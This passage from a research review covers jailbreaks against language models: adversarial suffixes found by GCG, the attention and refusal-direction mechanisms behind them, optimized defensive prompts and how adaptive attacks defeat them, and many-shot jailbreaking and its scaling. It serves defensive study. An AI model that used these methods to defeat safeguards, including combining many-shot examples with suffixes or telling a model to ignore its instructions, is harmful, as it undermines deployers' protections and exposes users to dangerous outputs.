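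The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles do. Meade's team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They also used more varied requests and judged the responses with a trained classifier instead of searching for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed the scoring of Zou's team, lists 29 such phrases. Scoring by refusal phrases probably overstates the success of suffix attacks more than that of most other attacks, because gibberish can easily produce a confused answer without an apology.

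Some suffixes in Meade's study failed to transfer because the search never found one that worked well even on the models it was optimized on. Suffixes optimized directly on Llama 2 13B added only 4 points on that model, and two of the three suffixes optimized on both sizes of Llama 2 together produced no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and say explicitly that transferable suffixes for these models may exist, but their results refute the idea that GCG finds them reliably.

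They trained one copy of Llama 2 only on examples of good answers, taken from the original model's responses. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, but GCG broke it within a few steps of the search. A low compliance rate on plain requests therefore doesn't predict resistance to suffixes, and there is no obvious reason it would be a better predictor when the refusals come from a system prompt.

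Later studies disagree about how well GCG works even without transfer. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B, all on requests from the same benchmark, that range from 23.7% to 88%. Part of the spread comes from differences in how the suffixes were optimized. The 88% rate is for one suffix on the requests it was optimized on. When Zou's team optimized a separate suffix for each request, the rate was 56%. Randomness in the search seems to matter too. In new experiments on Gemma and Llama 3.1, *Sockpuppetting* found that GCG did about as well as the plain request. The search in these experiments stopped early when it made no progress, which may have weakened the attack, and developers may have trained the newer models against GCG because it is well known.

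Some recent models are still vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and found that GCG succeeded more often on requests involving code than on requests from safety benchmarks. A deployer who tests a safety prompt only on the usual benchmark requests could miss the requests on which suffixes work best.

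In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. Transfer thus depends on the pair of models and on chance in the search, and results from four small models are weak evidence about today's commercial ones.

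### Suffixes with a safety prompt in place

The safety prompt used most often in suffix experiments is the one Meta supplied with Llama 2. As printed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), it asks the model to be as helpful as possible while being safe and forbids "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Meta later stopped recommending the prompt. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) attributes this to too many refusals of benign requests.

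One way to test this prompt against suffixes is to optimize a suffix with no system prompt, so that $b_m$ contains only formatting, and then try it again with the safety prompt added. If the suffix fails, the safety prompt has stopped a static attack. This result matters to a company whose users paste suffixes from the internet, but it doesn't show that the prompt stops suffixes in general, because this one wasn't optimized to overcome the prompt's rule.

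In the other design, the safety prompt is part of $b_m$ throughout the search. A failure then means that the search found no way around this prompt within the effort allowed. Only this design tests the defense, because an attacker who knows or guesses the prompt's wording can run the same search. It still falls short of Nasr and colleagues' standard for an adaptive attack, because GCG does not take into account how the defense works.

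Measuring what the safety prompt adds would require running the search many times both with and without it, using equal effort. The repetitions are essential because, if published rates on one model differ by more than 60 points, a single pair of runs could show almost any survival ratio.

*AttnGCG* (2024) has the closest comparison of this kind, and proposes a variant of GCG that also manipulates the model's attention. The main experiments left the system prompt empty for Llama 2 and Llama 3. In extra runs with Llama 2's safety prompt, both models were harder to breach and the search took more steps to converge. But an attacker does this extra computation on their own machine, before sending anything to the deployer, and with a universal suffix only has to do it once. The scoring may also slightly overstate the prompt's protection, because it counts any response with a refusal keyword in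 its first few words as a failed attack.

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* kept the system prompt in place for all its attacks on Llama 2 7B. This is the right way to test whether suffixes can get past the prompt, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt helps.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a wider set of results with the safety prompt present. It compares jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark whose rules require each model's default system prompt. Llama 2's default is the safety prompt, but Qwen's is minimal, so Qwen's row shows how the same attacks did on a model without written safety rules. The ranges cover two versions of GCG that use general suffixes instead of a new one for each request.

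| Model and default prompt | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | General suffix | Suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, safety prompt | 0.0% | 0.1% | 16.8% to 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, safety prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% | 8.7% to 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, safety prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.5% to 15.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B, minimal prompt | 7.0% | 28.4% | 48.4% to 73.3% | 79.5% |

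On Llama 2, handwritten jailbreaks practically never worked, while suffixes made for individual requests worked about a third of the time. Testing only the handwritten jailbreaks would have given this combination of refusal training and safety prompt a nearly perfect score. The table doesn't show how much each layer contributed to the resistance, because it has no rows for Llama 2 without the prompt. Comparing Llama 2 with Qwen doesn't show this either, since their developers trained the two models differently. A rule about evaluation also leaves it unclear whether the suffix searches ran with the prompt in place. If they did not, the figures underestimate what an informed attacker could do.

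The 70B model resisted the general suffixes somewhat better than the 7B model did, but not the ones made for each request, so greater size alone evidently wasn't enough to make the safety prompt hold up.

### Why a written rule may not stop a suffix

*AmpleGCG* (2024) argues that suffixes differ in kind from attacks that exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. A developer can use that same tendency to defend the model with a stricter system prompt, but a gibberish suffix contains no instructions for the prompt to override. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2's safety prompt added steps to the search in *AttnGCG*, which wouldn't have happened if suffixes bypassed instructions altogether.

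An early hypothesis was that a model may process a gibberish suffix much like a meaningful harmful passage and continue it. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that universal triggers for GPT-2, an old and small model, lay close to the harmful target text in the model's internal representation. But GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome, so this can explain only part of how such suffixes work on chat assistants.

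Two more recent explanations concern the refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. They also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction.

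Ball and colleagues measured the suppression for 10,000 suffixes per model. If $v$ is the refusal direction, $a_x$ the activation for a request and $a_{x+s}$ the activation after adding the suffix, then

$$\text{push} = \langle a_x, v\rangle - \langle a_{x+s}, v\rangle.$$

Suffixes that pushed a model further away from refusal transferred better to new requests and new models, and requests that triggered a weak refusal signal were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other.

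This suggests how a safety prompt could help for a while. In an invented example, a request starts with a refusal score of 10, the model refuses above 5, and a suffix lowers the score by 6, so the attack works. If a safety prompt raises the starting score to 14, the same suffix only lowers it to 8, and the model refuses until a new search finds a suffix that lowers the score by 9. Real effects may not add up so neatly, but this pattern would match the longer searches against Llama 2's prompt.

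In a different experiment, Arditi's team edited the weights of Llama 2 so that the model could no longer represent the refusal direction, then measured compliance with and without the safety prompt. The prompt reduced the edited models' compliance from 79.9% to 22.6% of requests for the 7B model, from 61.0% to 6.9% for the 13B and from 62.9% to 4.4% for the 70B, which are survival ratios of 0.28, 0.11 and 0.07. Although this attack edited the weights rather than using suffixes, the results indicate that Llama 2's refusals under the safety prompt didn't depend entirely on that direction. The team's further analysis suggests that the wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain this, and that Llama 2 may respond more strongly than Qwen to system-level instructions.

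If so, a suffix that gets past the safety prompt probably has to do more than suppress the refusal direction. The attention account offers a candidate. When a language model processes a token, it gathers information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token $i$ a share

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

based on a score $z_i$. The shares add up to 1, so a token can only gain at the expense of others. Suppose a suffix increases its share from 10% to 70% and everything else shrinks in proportion. A rule in the system prompt that had 9% of the attention is left with 3%. The harmful request loses two thirds of its share too, and that request is what triggers a trained refusal. One string could weaken both defenses this way without containing anything aimed at either.

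In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how attention to a harmful request changed during GCG searches on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the attention on the request when the suffix was present by the attention on it when it stood alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end, and the other three models showed the same decline. They also found the effect in automated jailbreaks that use readable text rather than gibberish, and in many-shot jailbreaking.

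A falling share of attention could be a side effect of a successful jailbreak, so experiments that interfere with attention are more informative. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single request. Most suffixes also worked on more than 2% of other requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. When they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer, nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. Most still failed when they wrote an agreeable opening into the answer, so the suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". Conversely, copying the attention output at those formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks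 succeed.

At these positions, the suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the contribution of the harmful request almost vanished. The suffixes also appeared to suppress the formatting text before the request. A system prompt sits in that part of the sequence, so a written rule might lose influence in the same way. This is only an inference, since a formatting marker is not a rule that the model has learned to obey. Measuring how much a safety prompt contributes at the final tokens, with and without a suffix, would test it.

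The explanation has limits even for the models it was tested on. The correlation between how strongly a suffix captured attention and how many requests it worked for was 0.55 in the layer where the correlation was strongest. It also held among attempts that the model refused, so a suffix can capture a good deal of attention and still fail. Ben-Tov's team repeated the main comparisons on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and some of the others on Llama 3.1 8B, but the same mechanism may not dominate in commercial models many times larger.

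A safety rule placed after the user's message, as in a sandwich prompt or the second half of a self-reminder, might compete for attention better than a rule at the start, because it sits between the suffix and the tokens that the suffix has to capture. Xie and colleagues found that the first half of the reminder protected ChatGPT more than the second, but their attacks were handwritten personas, not optimized suffixes. Even if later placement helps, an attacker who knows the closing text can include it in $e_m$ and run the search again.

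Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried a defense that scales down the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the final tokens. On a set of suffix attacks that succeeded 60% of the time, this cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1. It lowered scores on two general benchmarks by about two points at most. The defense requires access to the model's internal computation. A deployer who can only add text has to find words, or a machine-optimized string, that keep enough of the model's attention despite the suffix.

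## Safety prompts found by optimization

The search methods that find tokens to make a model comply with a jailbreak can also find tokens that make it refuse. A program tries thousands of wordings of a safety prompt and keeps the one that makes refusals most likely. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) adds an attacker to the search, so that the program tests each candidate against jailbreaks made to defeat an earlier version of it.

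### One round of robust prompt optimization

The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a model, such as an image classifier, on inputs altered to fool it. For a safety prompt, it leads to a min-max problem:

$$\min_{d}\ \sum_{j}\ \max_{a\in A}\ \left[-\log p\left(r_j \mid a(x_j), d\right)\right].$$

Here $x_j$ is a harmful request, $a$ is an attack that turns it into the jailbreak $a(x_j)$, $A$ is the set of attacks under consideration, $d$ is the string of defensive tokens, and $r_j$ is a refusal. The expression in brackets is the refusal loss. It is zero when the model gives that refusal with probability 1, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. The inner maximum selects the attack that makes a refusal least likely, and the outer minimum selects the tokens that keep the loss low under that attack.

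Robust prompt optimization (RPO) solves a slightly different problem. Its attacker picks the jailbreak that makes an agreeable opening $y_j$ most likely,

$$a_j^{*} = \arg\min_{a\in A}\ \left[-\log p\left(y_j \mid a(x_j), d\right)\right],$$

and the defender then minimizes the refusal loss on that jailbreak. The two problems usually have similar solutions, because a model that is likely to begin with "Sure" is unlikely to begin with an apology. But an attack that gets the model to answer in code makes a refusal unlikely without making this particular opening likely, so RPO's attacker could overlook it.

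Zhou's team searched for a suffix of 20 tokens that the deployer adds after the user's message. They used Llama 2 7B, 25 requests from AdvBench (a list of harmful requests) and three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat. For the forbidden cake request, one round goes like this:

1. The program adds the current defensive suffix to the request and runs GCG and PAIR with it in place, until they beat it or use up their budget. The handwritten jailbreak stays as it is.
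2. It computes how likely each jailbreak makes the opening "Sure, here is a recipe for plum cake." If the probabilities are 67% for GCG, 33% for PAIR and 14% for the handwritten jailbreak, it keeps the one from GCG.
3. It updates the defensive suffix the way GCG updates an adversarial one, keeping the candidate out of 64 that has the lowest refusal loss over all 25 requests.
4. It repeats step 3 for 50 steps with the same jailbreaks, then returns to step 1.

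The whole search takes 500 steps, so the attacker gets only about ten turns.

### Prompt adversarial tuning and defensive prompt patches

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their program alternates between an attack suffix of 20 tokens, shared by all the harmful requests, and a defensive prefix of 15 tokens, updating both with GCG's search method for 100 rounds. The prefix minimizes

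$$\alpha\, L_{\text{harmless}}(d) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{refusal}}(d),$$

where $L_{\text{harmless}}$ is low if the model still gives the reference answers to ordinary questions. A smaller $\alpha$ made Vicuna more resistant to attacks but lowered its score on exam questions.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, looked for readable text instead. They start with a handwritten draft and have GPT-4 rewrite it several times. A program scores each version by

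$$\alpha \log p(\text{refusal}) + \beta \log p(\text{helpful answer}),$$

where the first probability is for harmful requests and the second for harmless ones. It keeps the best versions, replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between versions and has GPT-4 revise the results. This search needs output probabilities but no gradients. Xiong's team adapted it from AutoDAN, an attack that breeds handwritten jailbreaks in the same way.

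| | RPO | Prompt adversarial tuning | Defensive prompt patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search changes | 20 tokens | 15 tokens | Words and sentences of a draft |
| Position | After the user's message | Before the user's message | After the user's message |
| Attacks in the search | GCG, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks | One shared suffix | None |
| Harmless requests in the search | None | 100 questions from a search engine | 100 everyday instructions |
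| Readable result | No | No | Yes |

The patch for Llama 2 reads, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The one for Mistral 7B reads, "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." Xiong and colleagues count the patches' readability as an advantage. Both are fluent, but the first never mentions harm or refusal, and the second mentions an apology only in an unrelated context. A deployer could therefore read both without learning why they work or when they would stop working.

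### Results against existing jailbreaks

Zhou's team first tested RPO on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks. The suffix found on Llama 2 reduced PAIR's ASR from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 4% to 0% on Llama 2 itself. The suffix did poorly against a handwritten persona jailbreak, even though the search had included such jailbreaks. ASR fell only from 79% to 70% on Vicuna and from 58% to 45% on Qwen.

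The next test used HarmBench, with a wider range of requests and four attacks not used in the search: AutoDAN, TAP (a branching version of PAIR), a method that rewrites requests to be persuasive, and one in which a language model writes attacks from examples. The table gives ASR per request, with the survival ratio in brackets.

| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | PAIR on HarmBench | Average of the four new attacks on HarmBench |
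|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 82% to 16% (0.20) | 50.3% to 32.5% (0.65) | 43.0% to 31.9% (0.74) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% to 0% (0.00) | 9.4% to 5.0% (0.53) | 4.2% to 2.0% (0.46) |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% to 6% (0.08) | 36.3% to 29.4% (0.81) | 21.1% to 18.0% (0.86) |
| GPT-4 | 50% to 6% (0.12) | 33.8% to 31.2% (0.92) | 14.8% to 13.5% (0.91) |

On GPT-4, the suffix stopped most PAIR jailbreaks on one benchmark and hardly any on the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to new attacks and a broader range of requests, including copyright infringement. But the search included PAIR, so new attacks can't explain why RPO did so much worse against it on HarmBench. The remaining explanations are differences in the requests, the judging or the jailbreaks themselves, and under any of them the 6% is weak evidence of how RPO would do elsewhere.

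Mo and colleagues reported larger reductions against five attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and one that uses examples of compliance. Their prefix cut the average attack success rate from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna 7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2 7B. A prefix optimized on two Vicuna models also worked on commercial models, cutting the average from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4.

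Their comparison with handwritten prompts is less convincing. The prompt they list as a self-reminder is an instruction to rank safety above helpfulness, so it's closer to goal prioritization. On Vicuna, the ASR with this prompt is identical to the ASR with no defense for all five attacks. Any added text should change at least a few answers, so the prompt may not have reached the model. On Llama 2, the same prompt cut the average ASR to 1.4%, nearly as low as with the optimized prefix.

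The defensive patches cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 98.5% to 2.0% on Mistral 7B. Xiong and colleagues judged answers by checking for stock refusal phrases, so confused answers could count as successes. This may explain why requests in Base64 (an encoding of text as letters and digits) were counted as successes 99% of the time on undefended Llama 2. Excluding Base64 raises Llama 2's survival ratio (the defended success rate divided by the undefended one) only from 0.07 to 0.10.

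The patches achieved this even though they were optimized without an attacker, on plain harmful requests paired with refusals. In Xiong's tests on Llama 2, the patch also beat RPO's published suffix, which cut the average only to 16.8%. Good results against existing jailbreaks therefore don't show that RPO's min-max optimization helps.

### Cost on harmless tasks

RPO's suffix lowered four models' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Mo's prefix slightly raised the two open models' scores but lowered GPT-4's from 9.32 to 8.77, and it lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU score by about four points. Xiong's team measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With the patch, this rate fell from 90% to 75% on Mistral and rose from 81% to 83% on Llama 2. The rise may come from the patch's request for a "thorough" response,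 since the team found that longer answers win more often.

With RPO, the model sometimes comments on the gibberish suffix. In one example, it answered a question about cats and added that the end of the message seemed to contain a typographical error. Zhou's team suggests adding the suffix only to longer messages, since strong attacks tend to lengthen the request. Attacks like Takemoto's barely do, so their requests would not get the suffix.

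### Rerunning the attacks against the finished prompt

All three teams also let the attacker optimize against the finished safety prompt. They did this only on open models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't measure how well the prompts hold up against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

| Defense and model | Attack | ASR without defense | Existing attacks | Attacks rerun against the defense |
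|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| RPO, Vicuna 13B | GCG | 58% | 0% | 1% |
| RPO, Llama 2 7B | GCG | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| RPO, Llama 2 7B, Xiong's retest | GCG | 55% | 19% | 92% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning, Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning, Vicuna 7B | GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning, Llama 2 7B | GCG | 36% | 0% | 12% |
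| Defensive patch, Llama 2 7B | GCG | 55% | 4% | 12% |
| Defensive patch, Mistral 7B | PAIR | 100% | 4% | 84% |
| Defensive patch, Mistral 7B | GCG | 99% | 2% | 39% |

Mo and colleagues argue that it is too demanding to expect robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the defense, and that the deployer can keep both secret. This is a reasonable reply to the GCG results, which depend on gradients, but not to the PAIR results, because PAIR needs only the model's answers. Any user with a script can run PAIR against a deployed assistant, and the safety prompt is in place during the attack whether or not the user knows about it. PAIR's success rate against Mistral was 84%, with at most 25 attempts per request at the settings Xiong's team lists. A much cruder adaptive attack, a sentence telling Mistral to ignore the instructions that follow, succeeded only 1% of the time.

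The patch still did better on Mistral than a one-sentence reminder placed after the user's message. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP each defeated the reminder on every request, but it was at a disadvantage because it addressed Mistral as ChatGPT.

The two results for RPO on Llama 2 are hard to reconcile. In Zhou's test, GCG succeeded on only 2% of the requests even without a defense, compared with 31.9% on the same model in the team's HarmBench test. An attack that weak could hardly have broken the suffix. Xiong's team ran a GCG attack that succeeded 55% of the time without a defense and 92% of the time when it could optimize against RPO's suffix, a survival ratio of 1.7. They used no system prompt and judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. Because the attack and the defense both added gibberish to the input, some of the responses counted as successes were probably nonsense. The 92% is therefore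 likely too high, but the claim of full robustness on Llama 2 is still doubtful. Nasr and colleagues later attacked RPO with stronger searches.

Xiong's team also optimized three patches for use before the user's message and three for use after it, then reran GCG against each on Llama 2. The attack succeeded on average 57% of the time against patches placed before the message and 15% against those placed after. This fits the suggestion that later text competes better with an adversarial suffix for attention, although six patches on one small model are limited evidence.

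### The gap between the formula and the search

In the min-max formula, a low loss under the worst attack in $A$ would guarantee protection against every attack in $A$, because no other attack in the set produces a higher loss. Zhou's team defines $A$ as every change to the user's message that fits into the model's input. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens alone. The search used only roughly 500 newly generated jailbreaks, about ten each from GCG and PAIR for each of 25 requests, plus a fixed set of handwritten ones.

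Let $F(d)$ be the refusal loss under the worst attack in $A$, and $\hat F(d)$ the loss under the worst attack that the program found. The attacks it found belong to $A$, so

$$\hat F(d) \le F(d).$$

The program makes $\hat F(d)$ small, but the inequality puts no upper limit on $F(d)$. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.1 on the known attacks and 6 on an unknown one, which correspond to refusal probabilities of 90% and 0.2%. Another suffix has losses of 0.5 and 1, or 61% and 37%. The program would choose the first suffix, which gives almost no protection against the unknown attack. Running GCG and PAIR for longer would help only with attacks these two methods can find.

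Zhou and colleagues argue theoretically that RPO generalizes. One part of the argument covers new requests under a known attacker. If the suffix protects the $n$ requests used in the search, the probability that its benefit on them exceeds its average benefit by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 25 requests and a gap of 10 percentage points, the limit is 61%, which rules out very little. The proof also assumes the suffix was fixed in advance, but the program chose it to do well on these requests.

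The part about unknown attackers has a more serious problem. As printed, the theorem measures the benefit of RPO as

$$R(\text{defended model, known attacker}) - R(\text{undefended model, new attacker}),$$

where $R$ is higher for safer answers. The defended model never faces the new attacker. A stronger new attacker lowers the second term, so the guaranteed "benefit" goes up, although Zhou's team interprets the theorem as showing that RPO may become less effective. The theorem therefore can't support a claim about unseen attacks.

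Their informal explanation is more plausible. They think the suffix strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse, which would help against many attacks and on many models. They found that optimizing a defensive suffix takes about an eighth as much computation as optimizing an attack suffix, as one would expect if the model already leans toward refusing. They also noticed no unnecessary refusals, even though the search used only harmful requests. If they are right, RPO should do little for models with weak refusals, which fits what Xiong's team found when they tested a second published RPO suffix, made for the less strictly trained Starling 7B. GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, and AutoDAN's only from 99% to 98%.

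### Later methods

*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes RPO and prompt adversarial tuning for adding the same tokens to every message. In its method, a small neural network computes a defensive vector from the model's internal representation of each message at a middle layer, then inserts the vector at that layer. The paper reports that this works better than fixed prompts, especially on models with weak refusal training and on harmless requests that look harmful.

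The defense varies with the message but doesn't adapt to the attacker. Obidov's team trains the network on a fixed dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with target answers, whereas RPO alternates between training the defense and updating the attack. After training, the network is fixed, so an attacker with the weights can optimize against it. Like Ben-Tov's defense, this one needs access to the model's internal computation.

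*DARWIN* (2026) addresses the problem of a small, fixed set of attacks more directly. Its attacker keeps developing new jailbreak strategies, and the defense trains on the results. The defense caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. But it is a separate model that filters messages, so this result doesn't show that a 20-token safety prompt could keep up with such an attacker.

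## Many-shot prompting and how its success grows

Many-shot jailbreaking requires only a long prompt, without gradients or a search program. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. For example, an attacker who wants the forbidden plum cake recipe might first show two hundred exchanges in which an assistant gives out recipes for other forbidden cakes. The model tends to continue the pattern, just as it tends to continue the pattern of refusals in an in-context defense.

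The attack became practical during 2023, when context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grew from the length of a long essay to that of several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested it mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They had a model without refusal training write the exchanges, then shuffled them and sent them as a single query. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to the real request in each of four categories.

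| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack appeared not to work with up to eight examples, but success rates were still rising at the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for PAIR, the most successful earlier attack on Claude 2.0 in HarmBench's published results.

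The examples don't have to resemble the real request. For requests about deception, examples taken only from the discrimination category failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as matching examples. An attacker can therefore ask about a subject without already having harmful answers on it. In most other categories, mismatched examples worked somewhat less well than matching ones, but the attack still grew stronger as more were added.

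### The power law

Success rates reveal little when the attack is weak, because zero successes in a few hundred attempts could mean a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. For $n$ examples, the average negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

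A lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets where the curve starts, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is its lower limit. For a one-word answer such as "yes", a value of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Long answers have much higher values because each token adds to the total.

Suppose $K = 0$ and the attacker needs to bring the value down to 1. Solving $C\,n^{-\alpha} = 1$ gives $n = C^{1/\alpha}$. The first row of the table is an invented baseline, and each other row changes one quantity in the defender's favor.

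| $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Examples needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples the attack needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, here 4, and halving $\alpha$ squares the number. A defense that only raises $C$ delays the attack, which may be enough if the context window is short. To prevent the attack at every length, a defense needs an exponent close to zero or a high enough floor.

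Changing the format of the examples moved $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same. Anil's team tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The changed versions seemed to work slightly better than the original, perhaps because they looked less like the conversations used in refusal training. A filter that looks for the usual labels would therefore not force an attacker to use many more examples.

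The formula is infinite at $n = 0$, so it can't describe a request without examples. The team proposes a version that stays finite, $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant. This version fit better at small $n$ for an older family of models.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. If this held generally, the most capable models would be the easiest to jailbreak this way. But on two harmless benchmarks, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fit the older family well. The study gives no error bars, so small differences between exponents are hard to interpret.

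### Refusal training and the exponent

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised $C$, making a harmful answer without any examples less likely, but neither reduced $\alpha$. The team then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks with up to 30. $C$ rose again, but $\alpha$ hardly changed and there was no significant change in $K$. Anthropic writes in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for general readers, that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

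An attacker can lower $C$ further by adding another jailbreak. When Anil's team combined the examples with a handwritten instruction that dictates how the answer should begin, harmful answers became more likely at every length. On HarmBench, combining many-shot prompting with other attacks raised the success rate from 31% to about 40%. In the worked example, halving $C$ from 8 to 4 cuts the number of examples from 64 to 16, so even a modest second jailbreak could make the prompt much shorter.

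Adversarial suffixes combined less well with the examples. The team used GCG to find a suffix and added it to every example and to the real request. The suffix made a harmful answer far more likely when there were no examples, but it had much less effect in long prompts. The team guessed that it worked only near the position where the search had optimized it. They then ran the search with ten examples already in the prompt and added the new suffix only to the real request. Its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of examples. An attacker can evidently combine the two methods, but has to run the search with the examples already in the prompt.

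*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* contradicts the result on the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper answer. (Panickssery also worked on the earlier study.) With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model answered acceptably about 55% of the time on one harmful dataset and 4% or less in a test where the attack tries to make it insult the user. After fine-tuning, both figures were at least 97%. The downward slope disappeared in three of the four datasets. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

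Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the training data, in which half the attacks used made-up role labels. Attack length may also explain it. Anil's team trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, three times the longest in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested on up to 48. They didn't test any attack longer than those in training, so the slope may not stay flat up to 200 examples. For the dataset where the slope remained, they project that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples, which would require four times the context window they used.

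They also tried removing the real role markers from the user's text, so that the attacker had to invent labels. Without any fine-tuning, this raised the share of acceptable answers to 99% or 100% on the three harmful datasets, but only to 27–46% on the insult test. They suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model fails to interpret the invented labels. Anil and colleagues found support for this when they replaced the labels with "banana" and "orange". Within a few exchanges, their model's internal representations of the two words came to resemble those of "user" and "assistant". Removing the markers would then help little with more capable models.

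### A warning before and after the attack

Anil and colleagues tried two safety prompts against attacks with 8 to 205 examples. For in-context defense, they put 20 other harmful questions, with refusals by Claude 2.0, before the attack. The second defense, which they call a cautionary warning, closely resembles the self-reminder. They add a paragraph before the user's message to tell Claude that the question may be a trick but may also be harmless, and that it is free to refuse. They add a sentence after the message to remind Claude to reply only if doing so fits its principles.

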